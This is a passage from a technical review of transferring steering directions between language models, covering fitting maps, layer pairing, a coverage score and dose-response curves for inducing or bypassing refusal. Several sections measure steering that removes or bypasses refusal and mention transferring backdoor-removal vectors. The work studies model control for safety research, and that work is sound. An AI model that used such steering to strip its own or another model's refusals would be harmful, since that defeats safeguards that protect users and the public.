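| Transferred, neural network | 11.4% | 34.4 | 12.1% | 42.7 |
| Transferred, rotation | 3.8% | 34.4 | 0.2% | 73.5 |

On Flux1-Schnell, the rotation was the safest option and did not increase FID, though its FID was higher with Mistral-7B as the reference (48.7). On Z-Image-Turbo, it removed nearly all unsafe images but made harmless ones much worse. A random vector also cut unsafe images by almost half on that generator while lowering quality, so part of the rotation's apparent safety gain probably reflects general damage to the images. The ridge map came close to the native vector on safety and image quality in both generators.

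Nonlinear maps have shown little advantage in these comparisons. The neural network performed about as well as ridge regression in the image generators. Armstrong and colleagues tried a smooth nonlinear map fitted on ordinary questions, and it recovered 54% of native refusal steering, the same as the linear map. A practical drawback of nonlinear maps is that the converted direction depends on the activations it starts from, so one direction can come out differently for different prompts.

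By contrast, early work by Oozeer and colleagues reported mixed or negative results for linear maps, according to Bello and colleagues, who also note that it fitted its maps on the same data as the vectors. The work mainly used autoencoders, neural networks that here compress an activation from one model and rebuild it in the other model's activation space. It used them to transfer vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. Armstrong and colleagues report that the models had at most 3 billion parameters, and their own linear maps worked at that size and above.

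It is also possible to avoid fitting a map for each pair of models. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, run every model on the same 300 prompts, called anchors. They describe a direction by its cosine similarity to each anchor's activation, which turns it into a list of 300 numbers whatever the size of the model. They average the lists from several reference models into one list, c, and convert it for the recipient:

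v = Âᵀc

The rows of Â are the recipient's centred anchor activations, scaled to length 1, so the result is a weighted sum of those activations. With Mistral-7B as the recipient, moving from the strongest negative to the strongest positive setting raised refusal by 22 percentage points on the main test and by 43 and 46 points on two other benchmarks.

Kim and Han acknowledge that this conversion is not an exact inverse. A direction v carried from a model back to itself would come out as ÂᵀÂv, stretched towards the directions in which the anchors vary most. The method also worked poorly for Gemma. In anchor coordinates, directions from Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models had an average similarity of 0.79 to one another, but Gemma's had only 0.19 to theirs. Armstrong and colleagues, who used ridge maps fitted on ordinary questions, got their best refusal recovery, 81%, in a small Gemma model.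 Gemma's poor match may therefore come partly from the anchor method.

### Which layers to pair

A map connects a layer of the reference model to a layer of the recipient, and the usual rule is to pair layers at the same relative depth:

recipient layer = reference layer × (number of recipient layers / number of reference layers), rounded down

Matching layers by relative depth would pair layer 16 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B with layer 21 of the 42 in Gemma-2-9B. Layers can also be matched by counting backwards from the last layer of each model.

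Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained a small network to pair layers between models. It builds each layer of one model from a weighted mixture of the other model's layers, and the weights can change with the prompt. They tested it on 42 ordered pairs of models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters.

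With the learned weights, the activation nearest to a converted one belonged to the right prompt 83% of the time for models of similar size, compared with 73% using relative depth. For conversion from a smaller model to a larger one, the figures were 81% and 69%. The learned weights were mostly concentrated near the layer at the same relative depth but spread over neighbouring layers, and accuracy fell when the researchers kept only the best layer.

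The learned pairing also transferred a vector that suppresses refusals better than the fixed rules did. However, that test changed activations at many layers, so the cause of a side effect would be harder to trace than if only one layer were steered.

Before refining how layers are paired, researchers need to check that steering works at the chosen layer. Armstrong and colleagues tested native refusal directions one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way through the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction could make the model refuse every harmless prompt at the first two depths, but at most 6% of them at the third. In Qwen2.5-72B, it had no effect at the first two depths and full effect at the third. They used the halfway point for every recipient except Qwen2.5-72B. If they had paired layers by depth alone, the failure in that model would have looked like a failure of transfer.

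Gan and colleagues choose the reference layer where the mean activations for safe and unsafe prompts are furthest apart, then pair it with the recipient layer at the same relative depth. They do not divide the distance between the means by the size of the activations, which tends to grow through the network, so the rule favours late layers.

### Which prompts to fit on

Armstrong and colleagues tested the effect of the fitting data most thoroughly. They used 11 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, which gives 110 ordered pairs of reference and recipient models. For refusal steering, they used Mistral-7B only as a reference because it refused just 9% of harmful prompts without steering, which left 100 pairs.

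In each reference model they computed a refusal direction, converted it, and added it to the recipient's activations at every token. They then counted refusals on 64 new harmless prompts. Unsteered models refuse only about 2% of such prompts, so the effect is easy to see. But the intended effect here is over-refusal, which a developer would normally count as a side effect. From five doses, they chose for each recipient the lowest at which its native direction made it refuse at least half of the prompts.

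They calculated recovery as:

R = (E_transferred − E₀) / (E_native − E₀)

E₀ is the refusal rate without steering, and the other two terms are the rates with the transferred and native directions. At a dose of 0.4, for example, the recipients refused 2% of harmless prompts on average without steering, 66% with their native directions, and 45% with directions transferred by a map fitted on ordinary questions. Recovery calculated from these averages is (45 − 2) / (66 − 2), or 67%. The main results instead use each recipient's own dose and average recovery over pairs.

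The table gives the main results for five sets of fitting prompts, along with a coverage score that measures how well the prompts suit the direction. The next part explains this score.

| Fitting prompts | Mean recovery | Mean coverage score |
|---|---|---|
| 600 grade-school mathematics questions | 2% | 0.46 |
| 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains | 54% | 0.88 |
| The same, plus 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts from other datasets | 88% | 0.96 |
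| The same 5,400, plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts | 102% | 0.97 |
| The same 5,400, plus 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts | 102% | 0.995 |

Adding 32 prompts to 5,400 closed the gap. In one case, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B to name three jobs related to programming while steering it with a direction from Qwen2.5-7B. The model listed the jobs as usual when the map was fitted on ordinary questions, but when the fitting data included harmful and harmless prompts, it refused in the same words as under its native direction.

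The fitting procedure received the text of the added prompts but no labels showing which were harmful. Someone still had to collect harmful prompts, though, and a direction built in the recipient from the same 32 prompts recovered 97% of the native effect. Transferring the refusal direction therefore saved no labelling.

Average recovery ranged from 12% in Qwen2.5-7B to 81% in Gemma-2-2B when the map was fitted on ordinary questions. With the 32 extra prompts, 97% of 500 runs recovered at least 80%, and the weakest recovered 44%. Most of the weakest runs steered Llama-3.2-1B, where the small native effect makes errors in the ratio large. With the full set of extra prompts, model family and size made little difference. Llama-3.2-1B steered Llama-3.1-70B with 101% recovery, and the reverse transfer reached 96%.

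The narrow maps failed because they could not extrapolate beyond the domain they were fitted on. Armstrong and colleagues used R² to measure how well a map predicts the recipient's activations. R² is 1 for perfect prediction and negative if the map does worse than always guessing the average. Maps fitted on one domain scored 0.48 on new prompts from that domain and −1.94 on the other eight. A single map fitted on all nine domains averaged 0.47.

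Prompt format also matters. The researchers transferred a second kind of direction, which picks the correct answer to science questions and works on a question followed by a candidate answer. The ordinary questions included 600 from the same science test, but without answers, and the map recovered only 16% of the native accuracy gain. Adding unlabelled candidate answers raised this to 88%.

Two other studies came close to native effects without adding prompts aimed at the behaviour. Bello and colleagues used ten million tokens of general text, and Poppi and colleagues used only harmless text. Large and varied data may substitute for a few targeted prompts, but neither study tested this.

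Better data for fitting does not always improve control. Armstrong and colleagues tested removing the refusal direction as well as adding it, subtracting each activation's component along the direction in every layer. In Phi-3-mini, adding harmful and harmless prompts to the fitting data reduced recovery of the removal effect from 21–69%, depending on the reference model, to 4–13%.

The cause was scaling activations to length 1. Phi-3-mini's own direction, computed from scaled activations, also failed to remove refusal, and the better map reproduced that faulty direction more closely.

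### The coverage score

Armstrong and colleagues derive a score that predicts, before any steering, whether the fitting prompts suit a direction. Suppose the recipient's activations really are a linear function of the reference model's, apart from noise:

y = xA + b + noise

If the direction in the reference model is δ, the native direction in the recipient is δA on average. Substituting y into the ridge formula shows that the fitted matrix W is, on average, SA, where:

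S = (X_cᵀX_c + λI)⁻¹ X_cᵀX_c

The transferred direction is therefore δSA on average, and differs from the native one only through S. The coverage score is the share of the direction's length that remains after multiplying by S:

c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖

S shrinks the direction most along the axes where the fitting prompts vary least. It multiplies the direction's component on each of the prompts' main axes by s / (s + λ), where s is the prompts' total squared variation along that axis. This factor is close to 1 where the prompts vary a lot and 0 where they don't vary.

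The two-number example shows how this can change side effects. Suppose the first number tracks refusal and the second tracks formal wording, with δ = (4, 3) and λ = 1, and both models use the two numbers in the same way. Ordinary questions might vary widely in formality (s = 99) but not at all in harmfulness (s = 0). Then δS is (0, 2.97) and the coverage score is 0.59. After rescaling to length 1, the transferred direction is (0, 1), which changes only formality. If adding a few harmful and harmless prompts raises s on the refusal axis to 9, δS becomes (3.6, 2.97), coverage rises to 0.93, and the rescaled direction is (0.77, 0.64), close to the original (0.8, 0.6).

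The score also limits the angle θ between the transferred and native directions:

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

The factor κ is at least 1, and is larger if the true relation between the two models shrinks this direction relative to others. If κ is 1, a coverage of 0.995 limits the angle to about 6 degrees, and a coverage of 0.88 limits it to about 28 degrees. If κ is 3, a coverage of 0.88 gives no limit. Since κ depends on the unknown matrix A, the bound is more useful as an explanation than as a guarantee.

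The coverage score works fairly well as a practical warning. Across 3,500 refusal runs, its rank correlation with recovery was 0.67, and it behaved much like a threshold. Average recovery was 99% in runs with coverage of at least 0.95 and 4% in runs with coverage below 0.8. Correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.71 across all the directions tested, which covered more than 16,000 runs.

For a given set of fitting prompts, however, coverage did not predict which pairs of models would transfer refusal well (correlation −0.05). To choose between reference models, Armstrong and colleagues instead inserted converted activations from ordinary prompts into the recipient and measured how much its next-token predictions changed. With the map fitted on ordinary questions, picking the reference model whose activations changed these predictions least raised recovery from 54% to 67%. The best choice in hindsight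 would have given 80%.

A high coverage score does not show that a direction is free of side effects. The score is calculated from the reference model's activations, and the recipient affects it only through the choice of λ, so it doesn't show which behaviours are entangled in the recipient. It also makes no distinction between parts of the direction. In the example, a coverage of 1 would mean that the map had carried over all the unwanted formality. Low coverage is a good reason to distrust a transferred direction, but high coverage predicts only that it will act much like the native one on the intended behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues compared the score with recovery, not with any off-target effect.

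Even an accurate map can produce activations that the recipient cannot use. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) mapped whole activations from a 160-million-parameter model into a 410-million-parameter one. The mapped activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the recipient's own.

The larger model answered 8.8% of 396 multi-step questions correctly by itself. Adding a small amount of the converted activations left accuracy at about 9%, which is within the margin of error. Replacing its activations with converted ones cut accuracy to 0.3%, or to 0.8% after correcting their length. Reinserting the model's own activations by the same route changed nothing, so the insertion procedure did not cause the drop.

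Replacing a whole activation is a far larger change than adding a steering direction, and the recipient was already weak, so the result is not direct evidence against steering. But it means researchers should judge a map by the recipient's behaviour as well as by how closely the activations match.

### What else a reference model can bring along

A reference model can transfer behaviors unrelated to safety to the recipient model. Gan and colleagues found a clear example in token-level methods, which use another model's output instead of its activations. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including a special token that ends the text. Token-level methods mix a safer guide model's probabilities into the recipient's, or use the guide's choice of token where the recipient is uncertain.

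Gan and colleagues applied the blending method to Mathstral-7B, a mathematics model, on grade-school problems. Its accuracy fell from 79.0% without guidance to 27.7% with Qwen3-8B as the guide. The correct answer appeared in 84.8% of the responses marked wrong, so most of the loss did not come from worse mathematics. The guide made Mathstral continue past the point where it would have stopped after giving the answer, and the scoring took a later number as the final answer.

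A more forgiving scoring rule would have hidden part of the drop, but the extra text would still have been an unintended change. The damage was also hard to predict, because with Llama-3.1-8B as the guide, the blend overrode the stop token about as often (in 99.1% of responses, against 99.2%), yet accuracy fell only to 76.1%.

Their own method, CREST, steers activations instead. It has four steps:

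1. The recipient writes the start of its answer without steering: 15 tokens for code and mathematics, one for medicine.
2. CREST compares the resulting activation with a safe-versus-unsafe direction computed in the recipient. If the answer appears safe, steering stays off.
3. Otherwise, the reference model reads the request with a safety prefix and, separately, the start of the recipient's answer. The difference between the two activations is the direction for that request, and a linear map converts it.
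4. CREST adds the converted direction for 50 tokens, after which the recipient continues unsteered.

The recipient still computes its own token probabilities, so the reference model cannot override them to control when a response ends. But the added vector changes the activations from which the recipient computes those probabilities, so a direction that happened to favour longer text could still delay the end of a short answer. Gan and colleagues' conclusion that CREST cannot suppress the stop token is therefore too strong, and any test of side effects should measure response length.

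Gan and colleagues call their map a Procrustes alignment, but they fit it by ordinary least squares on 100 prompts, without restricting it to rotations. Activations in these models have thousands of dimensions, so many different matrices fit the 100 prompts perfectly, and the data do not determine how to convert directions outside the span of those prompts' activations. The method also does not rescale the converted vector, so the actual dose depends on how much the map stretches it.

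The main results use Llama-3.1-8B as the reference for three specialised models. The last column compares scores on a test of the recipient's specialty with CREST's steering on and off.

| Recipient | Safety measure | Unsteered | Best token-level method | CREST | Change in specialist score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Insecure code (lower is better) | 18% | 17% | 14% | +1 point |
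| Mathstral-7B | Safe responses | 92% | 95% | 96% | 0 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Refusal of unsafe medical requests | 99% | 100% | 99% | 0 |

The safety gains are modest, about 14 of 351 coding prompts and 18 of 450 prompts for the mathematics model. With Gemma-2-9B as the reference, the mathematics model scored 91%, slightly worse than without steering. The scoring is also sensitive to how a response opens. Removing the opening words of medical responses before an AI judge scored them lowered CREST's score from 99% to 96%, mostly because this removed the refusal.

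CREST's unchanged specialist scores have the same limitation as InferAligner's, because steering stays off when the answer appears safe. One of its tuning experiments gives more information about the vectors themselves. Gan and colleagues lowered the detection threshold to a fixed 0.2, so that steering came on more readily. Insecure code fell to 10%, but the share of programming problems solved also fell, from about 23% to 5%. The model had therefore kept its programming ability because the detector limited when steering was applied. Anyone measuring the selectivity of a transferred direction should test it with the detector off as well as on.

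### Which side effects the transfer studies measured

Most studies of transferred directions set out to show that transfer works, and few measured much beyond the intended behaviour.

| Study | Measures beyond the intended effect |
|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Incoherent outputs (at most 0.4% on average with transferred directions); unsafe responses after removing refusal |
| Gan and colleagues | One specialist test per recipient, with a detector controlling when steering is on |
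| Oozeer and colleagues | A task that tests whether useful skills can be separated from a backdoor |
| Poppi and colleagues | Image quality and match to the caption on harmless prompts |
| Kim and Han | None scored; examples of steering along a mathematics direction show degraded reasoning |
| Bello and colleagues | None |
| Huang and colleagues | None among the three main findings |
| Sudakov and colleagues | None in the steering test |
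| Zhang and Xin | None; the only outcome was answer accuracy |

The image study comes closest to the comparison a developer needs because it reports how much both the native and the transferred vector reduce image quality. But its full results use only one steering strength per generator, and at that strength the transferred vector suppressed far more unsafe images than the native one. Its greater loss of quality may therefore come partly from this stronger intended effect rather than from the transfer itself. Separating the two explanations requires comparing the vectors at strengths that suppress unsafe images equally.

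## Measuring effects across doses

A dose-response curve shows how much a behaviour changes as the dose of a steering vector rises. Researchers need a curve for each of two vectors to find doses at which both have the same intended effect. The curves also show at what dose each side effect becomes too large and at what dose the model's text becomes incoherent.

### Choosing a dose scale

The coefficient α in the steering formula is a length on the scale of the model's activations, which differs greatly between models. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) measured average activation lengths of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B at the layers they steered. A vector of length 10 is therefore 0.6% as long as a typical activation in Qwen, 1.3% in Gemma and 29% in Llama.

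The convention for the vector's own length can also differ. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used coefficients of 8 to 14 for a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 for a Gemma model, and attributes most of the gap to such conventions. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) avoids both problems by scaling every direction to length 1 and using a relative dose, as Armstrong and colleagues did. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, writes the resulting dose as:

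η = (length of the added vector) / (average length of unsteered activations at that layer)

Researchers still have to choose which tokens to use when averaging activation length. In the Qwen model, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found an average length of 1,577 on the prompt but only about 840 on the generated text. An added vector of length 1,000 is therefore a dose of 0.63 relative to the prompt average and 1.19 relative to the generated-text average. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* avoids this choice by scaling the vector to each token's activation, and uses doses from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

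A dose of 1 on this scale can be extreme. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of steering by emotion in a model that processes images and text, reports activation lengths of 244 to 391, while the differences between emotional and neutral examples had lengths of 33 to 59. A dose of 1 would have pushed about seven times as far as those differences, so the study measured doses against the length of the difference instead. Reporting both units is useful because doses relative to activation length can be compared between models, and doses relative to the difference show how far the push exceeds natural variation. For a transferred direction, a sensible second unit is the length of the recipient's native difference of means.

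Relative doses don't make every layer equally sensitive. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scaled its vectors to the local activation length, which was about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model and 188 at layer 24. The vectors at layer 24 were therefore 2.5 times as long, and the text became incoherent there. A comparison of native and transferred directions should use a single layer.

### Spacing the doses

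A dose series has to cover the range where the behaviour changes. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) required at least five doses, with the highest at least four times the lowest and the midpoint of the response between them. A small pilot with a few widely spaced doses can locate the midpoint first. If it appears to be near 0.2, doses of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, each double the last, cover a sixteenfold range, and researchers can add more where the response changes fastest.

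Meeting the rule does not guarantee a good estimate. In data from Pinto's earlier work, Llama-3.1-8B had a refusal rate of 72% at a dose of 4 and zero at 8, 12, 16 and 32. Those five doses span an eightfold range, but all of the remaining change happened between the first two, so more doses above 8 would not have helped to locate it. Of the 25 cases in that data with a dose series in both chat and agent use, only one met the rule in both.

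### The logistic curve

Pharmacologists commonly describe a dose-response curve with a four-parameter logistic function:

E(d) = E₀ + (E_max − E₀) / (1 + (EC50 / d)^h)

E(d) is the response at dose d. The four parameters are:

- E₀, the response without steering.
- E_max, the level the response approaches at high doses.
- EC50, the dose that produces half of the change from E₀ to E_max.
- h, the steepness of the curve around EC50.

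Suppose a recipient refuses 40% of harmful requests without steering. Its native direction can raise this to 90%, with an EC50 of 0.15 and a steepness of 3. The recipient refuses 46% of harmful requests at a dose of 0.075, 65% at 0.15 and 84% at 0.3. A transferred direction has the same parameters except for an EC50 of 0.24, so it needs 1.6 times the dose to produce the same effect.

In pharmacological terms, the transferred direction has lower potency than the native one, meaning that it needs a larger dose to produce the same effect. Its efficacy, the largest effect it can have, is the same. If its curve had levelled off at 65%, its efficacy would be lower, and no dose could produce the full native effect.

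Raising the dose can make up for low potency, but it also increases the push in unintended directions. In an earlier example, a poor map turned the native direction (1, 0) into (0.6, 0.8). Restoring the full intended push takes 1.67 times the dose, which raises the perpendicular push from 0.8 to 1.33. A transferred direction that appears merely weak may therefore cause more side effects once its dose is high enough to work.

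*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) gives some theoretical support for S-shaped curves. It proves that, in a simplified language model where each concept has its own set of tokens, steering towards a concept raises its probability along an S-shaped curve. In the paper's tests of 12 concepts across 11 real language models, the curves were mostly S-shaped, with exceptions where the model drifted into producing punctuation.

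As the dose increases, most tokens become more likely and then less likely. Tokens unrelated to the target concept reach their peak probability at lower doses than related ones. A side effect might therefore appear at a low dose and disappear at a higher one, so testing only the highest dose could miss it.

At doses near zero, the average error in predicting ordinary text grows with the square of the dose, so doubling the dose roughly quadruples the added error. At very large doses, the model's output depends only on the steering vector, not the prompt. Experiments on a million tokens of web text showed the predicted rise in error near zero, followed by a plateau.

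Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always harms overall performance. Their proof assumes that the model has learned its training data perfectly, so any change makes its predictions worse on average. The proof does not rule out gains on particular tests, such as those *Does Steering Break Your Model?* found with weak interventions.

### Shifts in EC50

Pinto used logistic curves to test whether a steering dose chosen in chat has the same effect when the model works as an agent. The study covers only one model, so its method is untested for comparing native directions with transferred ones.

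The model received each task directly in the chat setting and in the ReAct format in the agent setting. In the ReAct format, a model alternates between reasoning, calling tools and reading the results. Pinto computed a refusal direction from chat and added it at the same layer in both settings, using 200 tasks per setting. Pinto tried to induce refusal in some tests and bypass it in others. An autonomous AI research system built and ran the experiments under Pinto's direction.

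After discarding incoherent responses, Pinto fitted a logistic curve in each setting and calculated the shift in EC50 and its logarithmic form:

ΔEC50 = EC50(agent) − EC50(chat)

Λ = ln EC50(agent) − ln EC50(chat)

The results cover eight combinations of model and aim, which Pinto calls cells, spanning six models. Λ is the difference between the logarithms of the two midpoints in each row. The last column shows whether both midpoints were below the dose at which Pinto considered the readings unreliable.

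| Model and aim | Chat EC50 | Agent EC50 | ΔEC50 (95% interval) | Λ | Reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce | 4.8 | 5.9 | +1.0 (0.8 to 1.3) | +0.19 | Yes |
| OLMo-2-7B, bypass | 17.9 | 12.4 | −5.5 (−7.9 to −3.2) | −0.37 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bypass | 17.0 | 6.2 | −10.9 (−15.8 to −4.6) | −1.01 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce | 33.0 | 20.6 | −12.4 (−13.7 to −10.9) | −0.47 | Yes |
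| Gemma-3-12B, induce | 2319.8 | 1433.7 | −886.1 (−945.4 to −806.5) | −0.48 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce | 17.8 | 17.5 | −0.2 (−1.3 to +0.8) | −0.01 | Yes |
| OLMo-2-7B, induce | 16.7 | 37.1 | +20.4 (18.9 to 21.8) | +0.80 | No |
| Starling-7B, bypass | 7.3 | 6.9 | −0.4 (−1.2 to +0.5) | −0.05 | No |

Llama needed a higher dose as an agent than in chat. Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma and OLMo (when bypassing refusal) needed a lower dose, and Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear difference.

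Gemma's shift of −886 looks enormous only because the model's activations are so large that Pinto tested doses up to 4,096. The logarithmic form removes the units:

Λ = ln(1433.7 / 2319.8) = −0.48

As an agent, Gemma reached half its maximal effect at 62% of the dose it needed in chat (e^−0.48 ≈ 0.62). Qwen2.5-7B needed 63% when Pinto induced refusal, although its raw shift was only −12.4.

Dividing by activation length made the doses more comparable between models, but not fully. Across the six reliable cells, the largest chat EC50 was 479 times the smallest in raw units and 22 times in relative units. Pinto had set tenfold as the limit for comparable doses. The first five cells were well within that limit, with a 2.7-fold range, but adding Gemma pushed the range past it.

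Comparing native and transferred directions would avoid this problem, since both act on the same recipient at the same layer. Researchers would scale both vectors to length 1, run them at the same doses on the same prompts, and subtract the native EC50 from the transferred one. In the invented example, the shift is 0.24 − 0.15 = 0.09 and Λ is ln(0.24 / 0.15) = 0.47. Researchers should report E_max alongside the shift, because EC50 doesn't measure how large the effect can become.

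The maximum effect on a fitted dose curve can also be misleading. Pinto found that the fitted high-dose levels in chat and agent use agreed to within 0.013 on a scale of 0 to 1, but did not conclude that steering was equally effective in both. When the aim is to bypass refusal, the curve levels off where hardly any refusals remain, whatever the starting rate. In OLMo, the high-dose levels were identical, but the largest effect achievable while the text stayed coherent differed by 0.18 between chat and agent use.

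### Why one dose is not enough

Many studies report a ratio of effects at a single dose, and recovery is one such ratio. In the invented example it changes with the dose even though the two curves don't:

| Dose | Native: rise in refusals | Transferred: rise in refusals | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 11 points | 3 points | 29% |
| 0.15 | 25 points | 10 points | 39% |
| 0.20 | 35 points | 18 points | 52% |
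| 0.40 | 47 points | 41 points | 87% |
| 0.60 | 49 points | 47 points | 96% |

A recovery of 39% at a single dose could mean either that the transferred direction needs a higher dose, as it does here, or that it can never produce more than 39% of the effect. Armstrong and colleagues used one dose per recipient, so their average recovery of 54% for maps fitted on ordinary questions could reflect lower potency, lower efficacy or both.

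Pinto found the same problem with the ratio of the agent effect to the chat effect, which earlier work had treated as a fixed property of each model. Agent use amplifies steering when the ratio is above 1 and weakens it when the ratio is below 1. In all five cells that Pinto scored, the ratio was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others. It ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 in Llama, and from 10.05 to 0.84 in Qwen2.5-7B when the aim was to induce refusal. Pinto added Gemma later, so this test did not include it.

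Llama needed a higher dose as an agent and Qwen2.5-7B needed a lower one, but at some doses the ratio was almost the same for both models. It was 1.00 in Llama at a dose of 9 and 1.04 in Qwen2.5-7B at a dose of 53, with overlapping margins of error.

EC50 does not fully describe the difference between two curves either. Shifting the chat curve sideways fit the agent data better than stretching it vertically in all five cells. This held in four of the five after Pinto removed the highest, least reliable doses. But in three cells the size of the shift varied with the level of response. For Llama, it was 1.25 at the 10% level and 0.78 at the 90% level.

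### A false shift from collapsed text

The largest positive shift in Pinto's data, +20.4, was an error. It came from inducing refusal in OLMo-2-7B, where the fitted EC50 was 37.1 for the agent and 16.7 in chat. At a dose of 30, nearly all the agent's coherent responses were refusals, but only 23% of its responses were coherent. At 43, only two of 200 were coherent, and neither was a refusal.

The fitting program treated those two responses as a collapse in refusal, so the fitted curve ran downwards, with a midpoint between 30 and 43. The program could not calculate an uncertainty from two responses and assigned the smallest one it allowed, so they counted more in the fit than any better measurement. In chat, no response at 43 was coherent, so that dose was excluded and the two curves covered different ranges. Reading off where the response crossed 50% gave a shift of −3.6, opposite in sign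 to the fitted shift. Pinto treats neither number as valid.

A coherence ceiling, the dose above which outputs degenerate and readings can no longer be trusted, guards against this error. Pinto set the ceiling by comparing the steering direction with random vectors of the same length. At moderate doses, the steering direction produced a larger gap between chat and agent responses than the random vectors did. After peaking, this advantage shrank as the dose increased, and the ceiling was the first dose at which it had disappeared.

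Pinto excluded a cell if either midpoint was above the ceiling, which removed OLMo (when inducing refusal) and Starling. In three of the remaining cells, the tested doses never reached a ceiling. In nine of ten curves checked separately, the midpoint was reliably below the dose that halved coherence.

### Pinto's refuted predictions

Pinto recorded predictions before collecting the data, and several failed. One method predicted the shift from how steering changed a model's next-token probabilities before the model wrote any text. In the earlier data, its predictions had ranked the shifts perfectly. For Gemma, it predicted a positive shift, the largest of any model relative to each model's highest tested dose. The fitted formula gave +56, but the measured shift was −886. For now, developers have to measure the shift in each model.

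Two predictions about the ratio of effects also failed. Pinto expected that the ratio could not be calculated in some cells, but every cell gave at least one value. Pinto also expected the measured ratios in three cells to be compatible with no shift, but only two were. Finally, Pinto hoped that EC50 could be measured where the ratio fails because the response is close to its limit, but no such case occurred.

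The evidence that shifts go in both directions comes from Llama alone. Without the doses at or above the ceiling, its shift was +1.35, with an interval from −0.03 to +1.59, which includes zero. The study's design also made increases harder to detect than decreases, so finding only one increase doesn't show that increases are rare.

The cause of the shifts is unclear. Activations were 9–14% shorter in the agent setting in all five cells Pinto checked, but shorter activations would push every shift in the same direction. The chat prompt also included an instruction to comply that the agent prompt lacked, so the two settings differed in more than format. Pinto planned to test the format's effect directly by editing the agent prompt's format, but did not run the experiment because a preliminary check failed.

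### Breakdown, reversals and resistance

Steered text can become unreliable before it becomes incoherent. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries written by 13 models. As the dose increased, the summaries first included made-up details that suited the steering, such as cheerful ones when the sentiment was steered to be positive. At higher doses, they repeated words related to the steering. A coherence check would detect the repetition but not the made-up details, so each dose also needs a separate test of factual accuracy.

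Toxicity steering had no measurable effect on Llama-3.1-8B until a coefficient of 2, where text quality also fell sharply. The toxic text may therefore have come from a general breakdown in the model's output rather than a controlled change. Topic scores rose until the coefficient reached 2 but had fallen at 5, as the text degraded. A logistic curve cannot rise and then fall, so fitting one to the whole range would distort the EC50.

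Standard checks can miss degraded text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that tests for loops and abnormal length detected no degeneration in some cases where vocabulary variety was a third of normal. They added a measure of this variety and rechecked every result.

A curve can reverse because the text has broken down or because the direction has a different effect at that dose. In the Gemma model, one direction was associated with disclaimers about being an AI. At one negative dose, it replaced the disclaimers with a collective "we" voice, and the text passed every coherence check. In the Qwen model, another direction produced a similar rise and fall entirely because the text had broken down. Researchers should therefore read the outputs and check their vocabulary wherever a curve reverses. They should report the reversal as a result if the text is intact, and otherwise leave the doses beyond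 it out of the fit.

Models can also resist steering while it is active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models practical questions while steering them towards unrelated topics. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability in terms of body positions, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a better answer. It corrected itself successfully in 3.8% of responses, while the smaller models did so in less than 1%.

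Self-correction was most common at intermediate doses, just below those at which the model's first attempts typically failed. At higher doses, the text became too repetitive for the model to recover. A self-correction rate of a few percent would hardly change most dose-response curves, but the rate can depend on the prompt. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track if it went off-topic raised successful self-correction to 14.8%. The experiments steered models towards irrelevant topics, so they do not show whether models resist steering towards refusal in the same way.

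An average curve also hides differences between prompts. A vector that works on average can have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some prompts (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*). An average response of 50% may mean that the model's behavior changed completely on half the prompts and not at all on the other half.

In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) recorded the lowest dose that changed the response to each prompt from refusal to compliance or the reverse. They tested every whole-number coefficient up to 12 for harmful prompts and 8 for harmless ones. They also counted the prompts whose responses degenerated at some dose. For their main score, they counted a prompt as a success if any dose worked, so the score overstates what a developer could achieve with one fixed dose.

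### Reading off a usable range

Plotting the intended effect and each side effect against the same dose axis shows which doses are usable. The usable range, like a drug's therapeutic window, starts at the dose where the intended effect is large enough. It ends at the coherence ceiling or at the dose where any side effect reaches its limit, whichever is lower.

Suppose the developer in the invented example needs steering to raise refusals of harmful requests by at least 40 points. Steering may raise refusals of harmless requests by at most 5 points and lower mathematics accuracy by at most 3 points, and at least 95% of answers must be coherent. For simplicity, the native and transferred directions have the same side effects at each dose.

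| Dose | Harmful requests refused, native | Harmful requests refused, transferred | Harmless requests refused | Mathematics accuracy | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +11 | +3 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | +35 | +18 | +1 | −1 | 100% |
| 0.3 | +44 | +33 | +4 | −2 | 99% |
| 0.4 | +47 | +41 | +9 | −3 | 97% |
| 0.6 | +49 | +47 | +23 | −7 | 62% |

Rearranging the logistic formula gives the dose for a required rise R, where R_max is the largest possible rise:

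d = EC50 × (R / (R_max − R))^(1/h)

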